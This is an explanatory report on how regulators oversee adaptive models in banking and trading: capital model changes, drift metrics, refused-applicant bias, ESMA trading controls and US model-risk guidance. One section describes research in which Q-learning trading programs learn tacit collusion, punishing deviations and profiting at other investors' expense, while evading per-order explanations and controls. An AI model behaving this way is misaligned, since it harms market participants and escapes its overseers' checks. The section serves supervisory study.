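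The EBA counts a re-estimation as a model change even when only the data are new, so a supervisor's approval of a retraining procedure does not cover every version it produces. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider can define future changes in advance and avoid a new assessment. A bank could still freeze its capital model and keep updating its lending model, but the law requires it to use the approved ratings in its own risk management and credit decisions, which limits how far the two models can differ.

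The thresholds count only reductions in risk-weighted exposure. This suits a rule meant to keep capital from falling too low, but a model that wrongly raised the estimated risk of one group of borrowers would not trigger them. Small reductions can also add up, as twelve monthly cuts of 2% amount to 21.5%. The draft treats changes of the same nature as a single change, which should catch this, provided that supervisors add up the retrainings. The bank decides how much the ranking of its borrowers must change before the change counts as fundamental, and a bank that wants fewer approvals has a reason to set that level high.

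The EBA mainly wanted to reduce the number of approvals, because applications had taken up so much of supervisors' time that improvements to models were delayed. In 2025 the ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models, 90% of them prompted by banks' own applications, according to Koranyi's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes*. The ECB announced that from October 1, 2026, banks could introduce most material changes shortly after applying. If a new model reduced the risk weights, the ECB would cap the resulting reduction in required capital until it had inspected the model. The cap works like the FSI's stricter floor, except that it is temporary. Until the inspection, a bank gains little from a model that understates its risk.

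The EBA's draft still needed the Commission's endorsement. In July 2026 the 2015 version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* was still in force. The ECB had revised its guide three times since early 2024.

### Measuring drift

A model can become wrong without any change to it, because the borrowers or the economy change. The usual first check is the population stability index. The bank divides its borrowers into score bands and compares each band's current share with its share when the model was built. For each band, it multiplies the difference between the shares by the natural logarithm of their ratio, and then adds up the results:

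PSI = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

| Score band | Original share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.667) = 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.081** |

Analysts customarily treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so 0.08 counts as stable. Yet 50% more borrowers now have low scores. If 10% of the low band, 3% of the middle band and 1% of the high band default in a year, the overall default rate rises from 3.8% to 4.7%, an increase of almost a quarter. The thresholds are conventions, and a bank could reasonably choose a stricter one for a model with a large effect on its capital.

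Retraining can hide drift if the bank updates the reference shares each time. Suppose one percentage point of borrowers moves from the high band to the low band every month for 20 months, leaving 40% in the low band, 50% in the middle and 10% in the high band. Compared with the original shares, the index is 0.36, a major shift. Compared with the previous month's shares, it never exceeds 0.002. A bank that retrains every month therefore needs a fixed reference as well as a moving one.

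The index also misses any change in the relation between score and default, because it uses only the scores. If the shares stay at 20%, 50% and 30% while the default rate in every band doubles, the index is zero and the model estimates half the true risk. In the mortgage example, estimating a default rate of 1% when the true rate was 2% left the bank with 36% too little capital.

Only loan outcomes can reveal this kind of drift, and they take time. With 1,000 loans in a band and a predicted default rate of 1%, a bank expects about 10 defaults after a year, and 20 would be a strong warning. With 100 loans, it expects one, and two would mean very little. Even a strong warning could be the result of a recession rather than drift. A capital model is supposed to match the average default rate over good and bad years, so one bad year does not prove it wrong. Blattner and colleagues similarly argue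 that judging lenders by results alone cannot easily separate bad choices from bad luck.

### Outcomes nobody sees

A lender learns the outcome only of the loans it grants, so some of its errors become permanent. Suppose a group of applicants, such as people who have just changed jobs, has a true default risk of 6%. The lender from the first section would profit from lending to anyone whose risk is below about 7.7%. It starts with 20 loans to this group, and three borrowers default. The chance of three or more defaults is about one in nine. If the lender retrains its model on these results alone, the model estimates a risk of 15% and the lender refuses the whole group. It then receives no new data on the group, so retraining cannot correct the estimate.

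The opposite mistake, an estimate that is too low, corrects itself. If none of the 20 had defaulted, the lender would have kept lending to the group, seen more defaults and raised its estimate. A lender that retrains often therefore tends to correct its overly generous lending but not its unjustified refusals. Monitoring the accepted loans cannot detect those refusals, because the model may be quite accurate for the people it accepts.

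Lenders sometimes fill the gap by assuming outcomes for refused applicants, as Blattner and colleagues did, or by checking how those applicants repaid other lenders. A more reliable method is to lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse. With the first section's figures, a £100 loan to someone with a 12% risk loses £2.80 on average, so a thousand such loans would cost £2,800 and produce about 120 defaults to learn from. With loans of £10,000, the same information would cost £280,000, and the lender would be knowingly lending to people who are more likely than its usual customers to struggle to repay.

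Missing outcomes matter less for capital at first, because a bank holds capital only against loans it has granted. They matter more when the bank relaxes its lending standards, because its new borrowers resemble people it used to refuse and on whom it has no data. Under the EBA's draft, a bank must get approval to extend a model to additional loans unless it can prove that its data represent them. But new loans of a type the bank already rates do not count as an extension, so a bank could apparently lower the score it requires for a mortgage and keep calculating capital with a model never tested on the new borrowers.

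## Trading programs that learn: collusion experiments and the controls on live algorithms

Unlike a lender, a trading program can measure what its decision earned within seconds, so it can keep learning while it trades. When several such programs share a market, each learns from prices that the others' trades have affected. In simulations, economists have found that these programs can learn to hold back their orders as members of a cartel would, even though they cannot communicate and were not instructed to do so. An explanation of why a program sent an order is unlikely to reveal this behavior, so supervisors rely more on controls that work without explanations.

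### How a Q-learning program learns

Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise and a column for every order it can send. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of how much the program will earn in total if it sends that order in that situation and picks the best order in every later round. After each trade, it corrects one cell:

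new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the situation, x the order, π the profit it earned and s′ the situation that came next. The last term is the highest Q-value in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets relative to all earlier ones. The discount factor ρ, slightly below 1, makes later profits count a little less than present ones.

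In an invented example, two programs know that a contract is worth £12 more than its usual price. Every lot that either buys raises the price by £1, and each program can buy 3 or 4 lots. If they buy 7 lots between them, both pay £7 above the usual price and earn £5 a lot. The table shows one program's profit.

| | Other program buys 3 | Other program buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys 3 lots** | £18 | £15 |
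| **Buys 4 lots** | £20 | £16 |

Buying 4 lots earns more than buying 3 whatever the other program does, so two programs that maximise only the current round's profit both buy 4 and earn £16 each. In a cartel, both would buy 3 and earn £18 each. A program that breaks this arrangement by buying 4 gains £2 in that round. If both programs then buy 4 for two rounds, it earns £2 less in each than it would have in the cartel, so buying 3 is more profitable as long as the other program responds this way.

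A Q-learning program can learn this without any information that the other program exists. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95, and the Q-value of buying 4 lots after a moderate price rise is £340. The program buys 4, the other buys 3, and the program earns £20. The price has now risen further than usual, and the highest Q-value for that situation is only £330. The new Q-value of buying 4 is 0.9 × 340 + 0.1 × (20 + 0.95 × 330), or £339.35. It has fallen, even though £20 is the highest profit in the table, because the next situation was a poor one. If the Q-value of buying 3 lots is £339.50, the program will now favour buying 3.

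A program learns only about the orders it sends, so Q-learning programs choose some orders at random, often at first and then less and less.

### Collusion in a simulated market

The current debate goes back to Calvano and co-authors (2020), who let Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts, the programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any program that deviated. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a financial market, where traders have different information and their orders move prices.

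In each round of the simulation, traders buy and sell a new contract that expires at the end of the round. Two Q-learning programs are given its exact payoff before they trade. The other traders are noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price falls below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price from the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders, which it cannot tell apart. It continually re-estimates what that total implies about the payoff, using the last 10,000 rounds.

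Each program chooses among 15 order sizes based on the previous price and the values of the previous and current contracts. With 31 price levels and ten possible contract values, its table has 46,500 cells. Dou and colleagues ran every experiment 1,000 times and ended a run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million consecutive rounds.

They measured collusion by comparing the programs' average profit, π_C, with two calculated benchmarks:

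Δ = (π_C − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

π_N is the profit when each trader competes, and π_M is the profit of a perfect cartel. A value of 0 therefore means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the two-lot example, an average profit of £17.50 would give (17.5 − 16)/(18 − 16), or 0.75.

In a market with little noise trading and many investors who ignored news, the programs' average Δ was also about 0.75, and they earned about 10% more than competing traders would have. As noise increased from a low level, average Δ fell and then rose again, but it stayed above zero at every level Dou and colleagues tried.

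These profits came from other investors' losses. With little noise, each program earned about 54 units a round, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. With much more noise, the programs earned the same, but those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Markets with more collusion also had less informative prices and were less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price further.

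### Punishment after a price move

With little noise, the programs colluded by reacting to prices. Early on, when both choose mostly at random, large orders earn the most, so the programs keep sending them as they explore less. When both trade heavily, they push prices a long way and earn little, which lowers the Q-values of large orders. Through random tries, the programs then learn that small orders do better after a moderate price move. Small orders cause only moderate moves, so the programs settle into sending them. After a strong move, large orders still have the highest Q-values, so a program that trades too heavily sets off a round of heavy trading by both.

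Dou and colleagues checked this by disturbing programs that had finished learning. They added an unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order, and on average the programs did not react. With disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both programs traded more heavily in the next round, by about the same amount in all three cases, and slightly more heavily than usual in the round after. This pattern fits a fixed punishment that starts once a disturbance passes a threshold. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, Δ dropped to zero, which is strong evidence that the programs were using prices to enforce collusion.

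### Shared learning errors

When there is a lot of noise, a program can learn little from prices about what the other did, so punishment cannot work. Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a round, and the other did not respond even though it had lost money. Both still earned more than competing traders would have, because both had learned to undervalue large orders.

The error comes from bad luck that the program never corrects for. Suppose that, in the example, noise traders buy 10 lots while the other program buys 3. If the first program buys 4 lots, the price rises £17 and the program loses £20. With 3 lots it would have lost £12. A few rounds like that push the Q-value of the larger order below that of the smaller one, and the program stops sending the larger order. If noise traders had sold 10 lots instead, the larger order would have earned £60 and its Q-value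 would have risen too high. The program would then have kept sending that order, and its Q-value would have come down to its true level.

The lender in the previous section made the same kind of mistake when it refused a whole group after three early defaults. The mistake costs the lender money, but two trading programs that both make it profit, because each faces a rival that trades less aggressively. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

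### Objections to the experiments

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than competition would allow and each could temporarily gain at the others' expense by deviating from the group's behaviour. The researchers concede that learning errors might not count as collusion in Calvano and co-authors' sense. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and the point matters in court, but it doesn't change how much investors on the other side of the trades lose.

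The programs also learn very slowly. Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds per run, which would take from about 230 days to 1,600 years at one round a second, or from six hours to 19 months at a thousand rounds a second. No real market stays the same for 19 months. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) had already named learning ability as the main bottleneck. Dou and colleagues reply that live training is impractical anyway, and that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. This only partly answers the objection, because a firm that trains alone has to invent its rivals, and a program that has learned to cooperate with invented rivals may not cooperate with real ones.

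The two programs also used the same method and had the same perfect information. Dou and colleagues varied the learning rate and how quickly random choices died out, and collusion persisted across a broad range of both. In these main experiments, they did not test a Q-learning program against a quite different kind of trader, but real rivals use different data and models. More programs also made collusion harder. With little noise, Δ fell as their number grew from four to nine.

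The market was simple, with one short-lived contract and a handful of participants. But collusion persisted when the market maker was itself a Q-learning program, and it grew stronger when the programs could see a longer price history. Cont and Xiong (2024) modelled competing market makers using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), the gap between the market makers' buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level.

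Traders built on language models weaken some of these objections. They finish most of their training before they place an order, so they may not need millions of rounds to settle on a strategy. Rival firms may also rent the same model, which would make their programs more alike. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that a market can be efficient even if its traders are naive, provided their errors are independent. If ten traders each misjudge a price by about £1 in unrelated ways, their average error is about 32p. If they all run the same model and make the same mistake, it is about £1. This argument is theoretical, and its importance depends on how much the data and instructions differ between firms using the same model.

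### How close real trading firms are

The AFM found no reinforcement learning when it investigated Dutch trading firms in 2022. It surveyed four large proprietary traders and interviewed their specialists about how each algorithm worked. It did not study how the algorithms affected one another, so it could not have detected any collusion.

The AFM also found that firms' answers depended on how the question was worded. A firm might say it did not use machine learning in its trading, but answer yes if asked whether its algorithms used a price or volatility estimate from a machine-learning model. A supervisor that asks firms only whether they "trade with AI" will therefore undercount those that use machine learning.

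The AFM wanted close monitoring of any move to reinforcement learning, because research suggested that such programs might manipulate markets or collude. Dou and colleagues report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has since approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that large digital platforms have begun to offer trading bots based on it. In April 2026 the AFM wrote that regulators needed to better understand how trading models interact, including when tacit collusion might raise trading costs. Nobody has yet shown that learning programs collude in a live market.

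### What the law and single-trade explanations miss

Antitrust law relies on communication or evidence of shared intent, and the programs in the experiments had neither. The American ban on spoofing covers orders that a trader intends to cancel. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent, because it also covers orders that give misleading signals or fix a price at an artificial level. But the colluding programs send genuine orders that are smaller than they would be under competition, and traders have no general duty to trade the competitive amount.

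The law deals better with a program that learns to mislead other traders, because the supervisor can at least point to the orders that misled the market. The AFM warns that self-learning models can manipulate the market without anyone intending it when their targets are too narrow or their safeguards too weak.

An accurate explanation of an order from a colluding program would look harmless. If a supervisor asked why the program bought 3 lots, the firm could reply that the contract was underpriced, the last price move was moderate, and 3 lots had the highest estimated profit. To find the punishment, the supervisor would have to ask what the program would do after a large price move. The firm could answer by running the program on such a case. Lenders can use their models in the same way to tell applicants which changes would have got them a loan.

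Even that would not reveal a learning error, because the program does not react to its rival. Its Q-values for large orders are too low, and someone could find that out only by forcing it to send large orders many times. Dou and colleagues could measure the collusion because they had built the market and could calculate the competitive profit. A supervisor of a real market has every firm's orders, which no single firm has, but it does not know what competition would have produced.

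### Limits on orders, and the power to stop

EU rules on algorithmic trading control a program mainly through its orders. The basic duties are in a directive, MiFID II, and the details are in a regulation, RTS 6. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) sets out how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national markets supervisors, expects them to apply these rules. The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why.

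The rules apply whenever a computer algorithm determines any aspect of an order, such as its timing, price or size, other than where to send it. They cover a one-line algorithm as well as a neural network, so nobody has to decide whether the algorithm "infers", a question that divides experts when they apply the AI Act to scorecards. The rules still apply if a trader approves each order, because the algorithm has chosen the order's features. They do not cover a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity if the trader then places the order without an algorithm.

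Before an order reaches the exchange, it must pass the firm's pre-trade controls. These set a price range, a maximum value, a maximum number of shares or contracts, and a limit on how many messages the firm sends. Another control stops a strategy that has been repeated too many times. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which neither a trader nor the trading desk can override alone, from soft blocks, which only warn.

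ESMA wrote its advice on these controls after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. A 2024 review found that most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. For example, ESMA considers it inadequate to check only the pieces of a large order. Suppose a trader tries to sell 50,000 shares but types 500,000, and a program splits the order into 500 pieces of 1,000. Every piece would pass a limit of 5,000 shares, but a limit of 100,000 on the whole order would stop it. ESMA also expects a running total, in case the program miscounts and keeps selling.

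None of these checks requires anyone to understand the program, but someone still has to choose the limits. ESMA expects firms to consider all the signals their systems might act on, including those from reinforcement learning and generative AI, and to record how often each control triggers. A limit may be too loose if it never triggers, and traders learn to ignore one that triggers every day.

Firms must also have both the trader in charge and an independent risk function monitor their algorithms in real time. ESMA does not regard the head of the trading desk as independent. Depending on the alert, the trader or risk staff may cancel orders, withdraw an algorithm from one market or stop it altogether with the kill function. If the algorithm belongs to a vendor, the firm must be able to stop it without the vendor's consent. This keeps a human on the loop, but if a person takes ten seconds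 to react, a program that sends 200 orders a second will have sent 2,000, so the automatic limits have to contain the damage until then.

These controls do very little against collusion, because they stop programs from trading too much, too fast or at absurd prices, while a colluding program trades too little. In the earlier example, any limit that lets a competing program buy 4 lots also lets a colluding one buy 3.

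### Testing, and when a learning program has changed

RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm before they use it. They must check that it works properly with the exchange's systems, analyse how it behaves in various scenarios, and stress-test their systems with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. They must test again after any material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the algorithm, and lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes for which firms should consider retesting. The law firm Macfarlanes calls the definition broad in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

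A firm that retrains its model every evening and keeps it fixed during the day can comply easily, because it has only one new version to test, approve and timestamp before the market opens. A Q-learning program that learns while it trades changes a Q-value after every order. Most of these corrections don't change its behaviour, but in the earlier example a fall of 65p in one Q-value made it buy 3 lots instead of 4. ESMA's definition, read literally, could cover every correction, since any of them may alter behaviour, and no firm can approve a new version several times a second.

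A more workable test would measure what the program does. The firm could keep a fixed set of market situations, run the current program through all of them each day, and count how many orders differ from those of the version it last tested. If more than, say, 5% differ, it would stop the learning and test the program again. The firm has to compare against the last tested version, not the previous day's, just as a bank that tracks drift needs a fixed reference. ESMA warns that small recalibrations may add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

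The situations must include rare ones, because the punishing programs in the experiment behaved differently only after unusual price moves. A firm that tested them on calm days would miss this. The firm should also choose the 5% limit before it sees the results, for the same reason that a lender should fix its reference group in advance.

The simplest way to comply is to stop a program from learning in the live market and release tested versions instead. The EBA's draft rules on capital models push banks in the same direction. If firms train their programs mainly in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues suggest, they lose little by giving up live learning. A firm whose advantage lies in adapting within minutes would lose more, and neither RTS 6 nor the briefing prohibits it from using live learning.

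ESMA still holds that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It also wants supervisors to check how firms cover AI in the yearly self-assessment, which the risk function prepares and senior management approves. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. This is a modest standard, because a compliance officer can know that a program learns from past profits and which orders it can send without being able to trace a particular order.

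### Logs, access and the Two Sigma case

Firms have to keep a record of every material change with its time and approval. For a program that learns, they also need to know which version sent each order. This is easy when Q-learning uses a table, because the firm can log each changed cell's old and new values and rebuild the table for any moment. With a neural network, one update may change millions of numbers, so the firm would have to save regular copies of the model along with the data it learned from.

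Records also protect against changes by people. In January 2025 the SEC settled charges against two firms in the Two Sigma group, New York investment advisers that trade with computer models. The SEC (2025) found that they breached their duties to clients by failing to deal reasonably with weaknesses in their models. Employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, but the firms did not fix them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

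This behaviour came from a failure to control access to the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into trades, and not from learning. One person could change them alone, which should not have been possible. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also settled a separate violation of the rule that protects whistleblowers. The SEC could act without a law on AI because investment advisers already owe their clients a duty of care and must supervise their staff.

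A firm could have prevented the changes by restricting who could edit the parameters and requiring a second person's approval. It could also have compared the live parameters with the approved ones every night and investigated any difference. Neither control requires an explanation of the model's trades. The nightly comparison works poorly for an adaptive model, though, because its parameters are supposed to change. The firm would instead have to rerun the learning from the log and check that it produces the same parameters. A mismatch would point to a fault or tampering.

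### IOSCO's toolkit

The duties in these cases belong to particular legal systems, but the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) has tried to give its members, the world's markets regulators, a common way of examining AI. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), published on May 25, is not binding and does not prescribe a method. According to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), it is meant to complement national frameworks.

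The toolkit has three layers, which Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized* (2026) lists:

- areas of risk that supervisors should consider
- tools for overseeing governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting
- indicators for tracking how firms use AI, with ways of gathering the information

IOSCO also published the toolkit as a separate document for supervisors to use during inspections.

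IOSCO's supervisory toolkit covers every type of AI, from older machine learning to AI agents, over a system's whole life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Because the scope is so wide, supervisors need a way to decide which systems deserve the most attention. The considerations include a system's complexity, the degree of human involvement, and the harm it could do to clients and markets.

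These considerations can lead to different priorities. A neural network that forecasts prices for a human trader is complex, but its errors reach the market only if the trader acts on them. The Q-learning program is far simpler, and anyone could print its table, but it trades without a person and its profits come from other investors. At Two Sigma, the harm was to the firm's own clients, and the weakness was in the controls over who could change the models. A supervisor who sorted systems by complexity alone would examine the neural network first and might never get to the other two.

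Because the toolkit is voluntary, its effect depends on how national authorities use it. IOSCO will next review how firms handle governance, disclosure and records, and it ran a survey for that review until June 26, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). Records of firms' suppliers may be especially useful. If five trading firms rent the same language model, each can test its own program thoroughly and still not know that the other four will make the same mistake at the same moment. A supervisor can discover that they share a model by asking all five which one they use.

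## United States: bank guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI, and the examiner framework that followed

American bank supervisors have mostly overseen models through nonbinding guidance. From 2011 to April 2026, one document covered everything from mortgage scorecards to bond-pricing formulas. Its replacement does not cover generative or agentic AI. In November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, published a separate framework to help its examiners assess those systems.

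### The 2011 guidance and "effective challenge"

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that turns data into estimates with the help of theories or techniques from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics. A method that relied on expert judgement also counted if it produced a number. The definition covered both a ten-line scorecard and a model built from 500 decision trees, so the agencies did not have to rewrite it when banks adopted machine learning.

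The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has the wrong incentives, and one whose report the head of lending can ignore lacks influence. In its version of the guidance, the FDIC suggested judging influence by looking for cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or how it used one.

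The people who use a model cannot replace independent validators, because they seldom challenge results that benefit them. A sales manager paid by loan volume will complain about a model that rejects good customers, but probably not about one that underestimates risk.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review every model at least once a year, validate material changes, log all changes to a model's code and let only approved people make them. Before replacing a model with an adjusted version, they were to compare the forecasts of both with what actually happened.

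Banks were also to track how often staff overruled a model, because a high rate often means the model needs revision. The Chinese lender whose officers approved many loans against the model's advice would have had to explain why.

### A narrower definition, for fewer banks

The three agencies replaced this text on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also used its bulletin to withdraw a chapter of its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

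| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts as a model** | Any quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to produce estimates | Only a "complex" method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
| **Which banks** | All those the Federal Reserve and OCC supervised, and mainly those above $1 billion in assets at the FDIC | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets |
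| **Model risk** | Adverse consequences, including financial loss and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| **Review** | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes warrant |
| **Generative and agentic AI** | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The agencies do not define "complex". Their definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A lending rule that a manager made up, such as refusing anyone with two missed payments, therefore does not count as a model now, and may not have before.

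The ten-line scorecard is harder to classify. Using it takes only addition, but a statistical method produced the points, so it is not obviously simple arithmetic. The bank judges whether it is complex enough for the guidance to cover. EU lawyers similarly disagree about whether logistic regression is AI, but in the EU the answer determines whether a lender has legal duties. The American guidance creates no legal duties, so a bank that misclassifies the scorecard breaks no rule.

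The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it uses many complex models or does business that community banks usually do not. But the threshold measures the bank's size, and a bank well below it can affect many people. A bank with $20 billion in assets could have a million credit card customers who owe $5,000 each, because their debts would total only $5 billion.

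### Rating models by materiality

The agencies want banks to concentrate on the models that matter most. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. Exposure can be measured, for example by the size of the loan portfolio, but assessing purpose takes judgement. Models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it.

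Suppose a bank uses a model built from 500 decision trees to approve $12 billion of mortgages and a neural network to predict which customers will open a marketing email. The mortgage model is complex and material, so it needs rigorous testing. The neural network may be just as complex, but little depends on its predictions. The bank can list it in its model inventory, monitor its performance and watch for any change that would make it material.

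The scorecard also looks immaterial because its portfolio is tiny. But if the average loan is $1,000, it approves 30,000 people and may refuse another 40,000. A measure based on portfolio size leaves out the refused applicants, so a stricter scorecard looks less material because it produces a smaller portfolio.

This follows from defining model risk as financial. The 2011 definition, "adverse consequences", could more easily include harm to customers, although its examples also mostly concerned harm to the bank. The laws on discrimination and refusal notices apply however a bank rates its scorecard, but a bank that rates it as immaterial will probably not test it enough to find a problem.

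### Other ways to judge whether a model is sound

The 2011 guidance expected banks to document a model's theory and logic, generally with support from published research and sound industry practice. This works much better for a bond-pricing formula than for a model made of 500 decision trees, which is built by searching past data. No published theory explains why such a model applies a particular correction to one group of borrowers. For these models, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies now accept interpretability measures, such as Shapley values, or a comparison with other models in place of theoretical support.

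For example, the bank might run 10,000 past applications through both the trees and a scorecard. If the decisions match on 9,400, the validators examine the other 600 to find out why they differ. Perhaps the trees approve many recent graduates whom the scorecard rejects. The validators can then ask whether there is good reason to expect those graduates to repay, and check whether any who got loans from the bank did.

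The exercise does not show whether the models are right in the 9,400 cases where they agree. If the bank trained both models only on loans it had granted, neither has learned from the applicants the bank refused, and both may make the same mistake. In 2011 the agencies warned that a good match between a model and its benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The new guidance omits that warning but gives such comparisons a larger role.

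The weaknesses of interpretability measures that affect refusal notices also affect validation, but they do less harm there. A lender must eventually choose a few reasons to give an applicant, whereas a validator can calculate Shapley values with several reference groups and investigate any feature whose importance changes a lot.

The American agencies ask for less than the ECB's guide or the Financial Stability Institute's proposal. Under the April guidance, banks should test more complex models more rigorously, but they do not have to show that they needed the complexity.

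### Footnote 3 and the model that updates itself

A footnote to the definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, the principles still apply to other AI models. For anything the guidance does not cover, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. The agencies define neither "generative" nor "agentic".

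The footnote sorts systems by technique, so it can treat two systems differently even when they do the same job. A bank can estimate an applicant's risk of default with boosted trees, which the guidance covers, or with a language model, which it excludes as generative AI. A bank that switched from trees to a language model would move its credit decisions outside the guidance, and the results of AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the decisions would also become harder to explain. Singapore instead wrote guidelines that cover all AI.

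A credit model that retrains itself every night on the latest repayments is neither generative nor agentic in the usual sense, so the guidance covers it. But the agencies never mention automatic retraining. The closest they come is saying that the timing and nature of validation can depend partly on the "frequency and scope of model changes". They also suggest that a bank might consider recalibration when a model performs badly, which implies that a person notices the problem and then decides what to do.

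The 2011 text was more useful to validators. It was not written with self-updating models in mind either, but a bank had to validate material changes, so someone had to decide whether an overnight retraining was material. Its comparison of old and adjusted models also adapts well to self-updating models. A bank could keep the last version its validators approved and have it score every new applicant alongside the live model.

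Suppose the bank grants 4,000 loans in a year. The live model, retrained every night, estimated the risk of each loan when the bank granted it, and those estimates add up to 80 expected defaults. The frozen version's estimates add up to 104. A year later, 110 borrowers have defaulted. Chance alone would usually move such a number by about ten, so the frozen version was close and the live model clearly predicted too few defaults. The retraining made the model worse, perhaps because it used data from a few unusually good months.

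Banks can run this test under the April guidance, but the guidance does not call for it. Some binding rules partly fill the gap. American rules explicitly require banks that calculate capital with their own models to validate those models, and Regulation B requires lenders to revalidate scoring systems that use age.

The guidance's scope is less clear when an AI agent retrains the model. An agent could watch for drift, choose new features, train a new set of trees and put them into use. The guidance would cover the trees, because they are an ordinary statistical model, but not the agent that designed them. A validator could use the guidance to assess each version of the trees but not the agent, which would be the source of a recurring mistake.

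### What examiners can enforce

Because a bank faces no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the April guidance, an examiner can no longer criticize it just for failing to validate a model. The examiner has to connect the missing validation to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice.

In 2011, by contrast, the agencies told banks they "should ensure" that their policies were consistent with the guidance and with "supervisory expectations", and many banks had good reason to treat that as an instruction. The agencies have since written the limits on guidance into their own regulations, and a footnote to the April guidance cites those regulations.

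A further restriction took effect on November 2, 2026, for "matters requiring attention" (MRAs), the formal notices examiners often use to require a bank's management to correct a problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the OCC and the FDIC can now issue an MRA only for an actual violation of a banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. A possible future violation is not enough, but an examiner can act on financial risk before the bank loses money. The Federal Reserve has its own statement of principles on the subject.

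Two hypothetical banks do not monitor their credit models. The first has $10 billion of car loans and loses half the value of each loan that defaults. Its model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default in a year, but 4% do, so the bank loses $100 million more than it expected. An examiner could probably show a material financial risk. The second bank's model wrongly refuses 2,000 good applicants a year, each of whom would have earned the bank $500. The bank forgoes only $1 million, a trivial sum for a large bank. Unless the refusals break a law, for instance because the notices give inaccurate reasons, the examiner has little basis for an MRA, even though 2,000 people a year are worse off.

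Under the OCC's revised enforcement policy, a practice that leads to action against a large or complex bank might not lead to action against a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

### Relief for banks and a gap for AI

The OCC (2026) presented the April revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves.

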